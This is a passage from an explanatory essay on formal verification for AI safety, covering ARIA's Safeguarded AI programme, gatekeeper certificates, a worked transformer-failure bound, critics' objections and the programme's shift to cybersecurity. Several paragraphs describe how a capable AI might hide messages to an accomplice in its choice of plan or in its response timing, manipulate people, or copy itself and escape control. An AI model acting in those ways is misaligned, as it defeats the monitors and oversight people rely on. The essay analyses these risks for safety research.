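This theorem is useful because it rules out a class of bugs and tampering. But it holds for every θ, including the parameters of a network that always ranks the worst action first, so it gives no reason to think that the trained parameters are good. The proofs of Moon and Varshney in the first section have the same form, because they hold whatever action the model returns.

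Suppose a helicopter like the Little Bird carried a learned planner in place of the camera. The microkernel would still prevent the planner from overwriting the flight controller's memory. If the planner sent a well-formed request to fly low over a crowd, the microkernel would deliver it, because the planner is there to send requests. To stop that, engineers would need a rule about crowds, a way to detect them and a model of how the aircraft moves. Britain's research agency ARIA is funding work on proofs that include such models of the physical world.

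A kernel makes a model's judgement almost irrelevant when people have stated exactly what they want, as with a theorem or a sorting program. But in the Collins pipeline, an AI agent also translated the English requirements into formal ones. If it had misread the incubator's safe temperature range, the verifier could have passed code that kept the baby at the wrong temperature.

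## Guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

Proofs about seL4 or a sorting program cover only what happens inside the computer. The most ambitious proposal in this field would extend them to the outside world, so that an AI system could run a power grid, for example, only after a proof that it is very unlikely to hurt anyone. David Dalrymple and colleagues named this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has been trying to put it into practice since 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million.

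### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The design combines a world model of the AI's surroundings, a specification of which effects on them are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification within the model. The result is a statement of the form

P(harm, according to the world model) ≤ ε

where people choose the limit ε.

Defining harm takes care because bad things also happen without the AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, gives an example requirement that limits the chance of injuring someone who would have been unhurt if the AI had done nothing. For an AI that controls a power grid, patients' injuries in a hospital blackout would count against the AI if it disconnected a hospital that would otherwise have kept its power, but not if a storm would have caused the blackout anyway.

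The 2024 paper grades each part on a scale, which the table below simplifies.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, or a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Probabilistic models that AI may help to write and experts audit | Models with a proof that they simplify physical law without contradicting it |
| Specification | None | Learned from people's judgements, or stated in ordinary language | Exact rules that people can audit |
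| Verifier | Tests on selected cases | An estimate that approaches the right probability as computing time grows | A proved upper limit on the probability |

A system can score high on one scale and low on another. For example, a proved limit on harm gives little assurance if the world model is a neural network that nobody can inspect.

Estimates that improve with computing time are also much weaker than proved limits. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the computation may not yet have found a whole class of bad outcomes, so nobody can rely on its current estimate.

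### How the gatekeeper works

Dalrymple calls the complete arrangement a gatekeeper. It works roughly like this:

1. AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit both.
2. Engineers train a neural network to do the job, such as controlling a grid.
3. Another AI model searches for a certificate, which is evidence that the network meets the specification in the world model.
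4. A small checking program, which engineers have formally verified, tests the certificate.
5. If the certificate is valid, the network may act. If not, a backup controller does the job, less well but with stronger guarantees.

Nobody has to trust the AI that searches for the certificate, because checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

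The certificate can cover a few hours rather than the AI's whole working life. When it expires, the AI needs a new one or has to stop. Ammann also suggests proving only that the backup controller could still recover over the next few steps, as in the Simplex architecture.

A very capable AI might still hide information in its choice of answer. If 1,024 plans would all pass, choosing one can carry 10 bits of information, which over many uses is enough to send a message to an accomplice. Ammann proposes that the AI must also prove that its plan is the only one that meets the specification. It can then only give that plan or decline, which carries at most one bit. This looks difficult because few practical problems have exactly one acceptable answer. Engineers would have to ask for the best plan, with a rule for ties, and the AI would have to prove that no better plan exists. A commenter on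 Ammann's post added that an AI could signal through the time it takes to answer.

### A certificate for a transformer

Suppose an AI decides how much power to send through a transformer during a ten-hour night. The world model has three states and limits on how often the transformer moves between them under the AI's plan. The AI supplies a certificate consisting of one score per state.

| State now | One hour later | Score |
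|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hot with probability at most 1 in 10,000, otherwise normal | 0 |
| Hot | Failed with probability at most 9 in 10 million, still hot with probability at most 1 in 10, otherwise normal | 10⁻⁶ |
| Failed | Failed | 1 |

The checker works out the highest expected score one hour later:

from normal: 10⁻⁴ · 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰

from hot: 9 · 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 · 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

from failed: 1

From "hot" and "failed" the expected score doesn't rise at all, and from "normal" it rises by at most 10⁻¹⁰. The transformer starts the night in its normal state, with a score of 0, so after ten hours the expected score is at most 10 · 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻⁹. A failed transformer has a score of 1 and no score is negative, so the probability of failure can't be higher than the expected score. Therefore

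P(the transformer fails during the night) ≤ 10⁻⁹

or one in a billion. The exact worst case in this model is about 0.89 in a billion, so the shortcut gives away very little.

The scores are a version of the barrier certificates from the section on shields, except that their expected value may rise by a known amount. A score whose expected value never rises is a supermartingale. A theory project on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding list, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, extends such certificates to rules in temporal logic.

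Real systems have too many states for a table of scores. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, suggests training a neural network to produce the scores and using a small, trusted program to check them. The network can be completely opaque as long as the check covers every state.

Because the overheating rate in the model is an "at most" figure, the engineers need only an upper bound on how often the transformer overheats, not the exact rate. If the real rate is lower, such as one hour in 50,000, the certificate still holds. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, is called a sound overapproximation.

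However, the gatekeeper also rejects some plans that would have been fine. If a heavier load might overheat the transformer in one hour out of 1,000, the same calculation gives a limit of one in 100 million. A gatekeeper that requires a limit of one in a billion would block that plan, even though the plan would work almost every night.

### When the world leaves the model

Now suppose that on one night in 1,000 something happens that the model excludes. The cooling pump breaks, say, or a river floods the substation. Then the best that anyone can conclude is

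P(failure) ≤ P(failure while the model holds) + P(the model doesn't hold) ≤ 0.000000001 + 0.001

If the transformer fails on one in a hundred of those unusual nights, the real failure rate is one in 100,000, ten thousand times the certified limit. Proving a limit of one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference to that rate. In the four-part bound, most of it falls under the first term, which covers cases that the rule omits.

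The second number can't come from a proof, because it depends on how well the model fits the world. If the operator keeps records for 3,000 nights and never sees a mismatch, they can claim with 95% confidence that mismatches happen on fewer than one night in 1,000. To claim one in a billion in the same way, they would need three billion nights, or about eight million years. Engineers have other reasons to trust a model, such as well-tested physics and experience with similar equipment, but those reasons would have to be extraordinarily strong to justify claiming one in a billion for the real transformer.

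### The argument that good enough models don't exist

Andrew Dickson made the fullest case against the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He starts from the premise that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory prepared to land the Perseverance rover on Mars, engineers used a tool that searched every state of part of the landing computer's design for errors. That gave them a guarantee about the design but not about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

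Many of the dangers that people want to rule out are much more complex than a Mars landing. One example in the 2024 paper is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that any sequence it makes is low-risk. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 simulated minutes of one stripped-down cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Simulating the virus's effects would also require data on the body's initial state, and mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

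Social harms may be harder still. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads anyone depends on who reads it and where they repeat it. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with the wrong date. Engineers lack both a specification and a world model for such cases.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimated that the DNA proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He noted that scientists don't know what much of our RNA does.

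Other objections would apply even if the model were good. A specification covers only what its writers thought of, and a powerful optimiser may find what they left out. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, thinks nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect account of what we don't know. The model also takes in sensor readings, and no proof can show that a reading is correct.

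A buyer can check every line of a proof and still not know whether the physical machine matches the one the proof describes, since the machine might contain a defective chip or a hidden back door. Someone who uses an AI over the internet can't inspect the machine at all.

Dickson expected AI to help with proving, but he thought modelling and specification were bigger obstacles, and experts have already spent millions of hours on them. He thought only superhuman AI could overcome these obstacles, and that the danger would already exist by then.

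### What defenders reply

Agustín Martínez Suñé, who later joined ARIA, objected that Dickson had misdescribed the target, because the approach relies on a calculable limit on the failure rate, not on a failure rate of zero. That is true of the 2024 paper, but less so of *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that Dickson also quotes, which presented mathematical proof as the only path to controllable AI. The correction doesn't remove the difficulty, because a limit of one in a billion, like a limit of zero, may not hold if the world behaves in ways the model doesn't cover.

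Ammann's main reply is that a model can be true without being detailed. Her example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. The robot then beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody proved how much the springs' behaviour could differ from that of real rubber. The example shows that a crude model can be useful, which most engineers would already have accepted, but it doesn't show that anyone can be sure such a model errs on the safe side.

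Her answer on DNA is to compare every protein a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and to refuse the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. She argues that this is enough to rule out human infection without simulating a body. The test would also block some gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It requires much less calculation than Dickson's, but somebody would still have to show that the predictions about pairs of proteins never miss a dangerous one. It also covers only human infection, so a virus that destroys wheat would pass.

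In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro proposes a simpler rule for the same machine, in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the machine makes only those. Engineers could compile that rule today, because it only requires checking each requested sequence against the list. It needs no model of the human body, since the board makes the biological judgement. The drawback is that researchers would have to wait for the board's approval before making new sequences.

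Ammann relies on monitoring to address the gap between model and world. If the readings depart from what the model allows, a backup takes over. In the transformer example, a monitor would soon detect it if the transformer overheated every week. If the monitor catches nine in ten mismatches early enough for the backup to work, the nights without protection fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. No improvement to the proof could achieve as much, but that rate is still 100,000 times the certified limit. The backup may also fail if engineers proved it safe in the same incorrect model.

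Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That goes too far, because if a guarantee holds only under certain conditions, there is good reason to monitor whether those conditions hold. He has a point about the word "guaranteed", though. Another commenter, who works on the approach, thinks it is the wrong word because they consider the approach one imperfect layer of protection among several.

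Ammann responds to the complaint about missing models by saying that the approach should start where the science is solid and small causes don't have wildly unpredictable effects. Power grids and supply chains qualify, but chatbots don't, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular people will do.

Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but dangerous AI in general to argue that it is important. He called it "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A second critic asked how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. The only answer in the thread was to limit how many bits the AI may ever communicate to people, and the person who proposed this admitted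 that nobody knows what limit would be safe.

This seems the strongest objection. Ammann wants to contain AI systems that may be able to manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers, and a certificate about a power grid doesn't cover either. She replies that many narrow applications could together limit the damage done by an AI that escapes control, because software, water supplies and grids would be hard to attack. That would be valuable, but it protects the targets without changing the dangerous AI.

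Ammann's prediction about AI's help with mathematics has held up very well. In early 2025 she pointed to a benchmark of competition problems on which AI provers had improved from 26% to 63% in a year. Less than two years later, AI had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. Her other prediction, that AI would soon help experts write world models, is harder to judge, because a proof checker can't detect whether a model of a grid leaves something out. In the 2026 thesis she accepts that as proving gets easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. She also lists how far AI models will remain steerable as an open question, since that affects how much of this work people can give them.

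She suggests using cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to match a proof to a machine. These could show that nobody has swapped the software since the proof, but the buyer would still have to trust whoever made the hardware.

### What happened to the British programme

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped to change how countries compete over AI. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he calculated when it would be rational for rivals to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. They would need to believe that the research could finish in under 15 years, and that the guaranteed systems would earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn in the meantime. He hoped a successful demonstration would persuade them.

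The work had three areas: machine learning, applications, and tools for writing models and checking certificates. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine learning area. It first funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months on proposals.

ARIA cancelled the main award in November 2025, shortly before its deadline. Dalrymple describes the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he had expected, and he now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the award was meant to fund. He told colleagues that they would probably end up choosing none of the teams, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the award immediately.

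ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the first round finish. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. Under her thesis of May 2026, the £18 million goes to the tools instead. Ammann writes in the thesis that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

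Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million. According to ARIA, their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. More teams can still apply to an ARIA call to build security software with machine-checked proofs and stated assumptions. They would work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team would attack each finished system. Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems used to communicate over dedicated wires and now often use the internet.

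*March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reported that the first round of physical applications brought in organisations such as AstraZeneca and the AI company Mind Foundry. ARIA highlights a team led by the start-up HASH that works on the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains, picked the most promising uses, and is now building and testing tools with companies. These are sensible preparations, but ARIA's description doesn't include a certified limit on harm or a comparison with how the companies work today. Another team, at the University of Oxford (2025), set out to analyse AI that manages business processes, using PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in models like the transformer's.

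### Feasibility and timing

The cancelled area was the one that would have tested the central technical claim. Dalrymple wanted it to produce a learned controller for an important and complex system, with proved limits on harm and better performance than uncertified controllers, at least in simulation. ARIA cancelled the area before anyone tried to build one, so the cancellation provides no evidence about whether such a controller is possible.

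Most of ARIA's reasons are about timing. AI was improving faster than the plan had assumed, so the programme had to be useful sooner. Dalrymple also told ARIA that information technology projects show results faster than projects involving physical equipment. Someone could accept these reasons and still expect certified grid controllers to work eventually.

One of the reasons is a problem that faster engineering would not have solved. ARIA had hoped to show that access through a gatekeeper was much safer than access through a general chat interface, which mattered as long as the most dangerous models might stay out of public reach. It now considers that hope refuted. Anyone who can download a powerful model can run it without a gatekeeper, however good the gatekeeper is. This is the problem of complete mediation on a global scale.

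The choice of cybersecurity is some evidence that other domains are harder. For a program, the world model is mainly a description of the programming language and the processor, which people designed and documented. That description is occasionally wrong, as it was with Meltdown, but much less often than a model of a river or a human cell. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both think that verified software is worth having, so the programme has moved to an area where its critics already agreed with it. Ammann still plans to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

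To test that extension, a team would have to run real equipment with a certified controller and publish how often the equipment did something the model had ruled out. In the transformer example, that second figure was a million times larger than the first.
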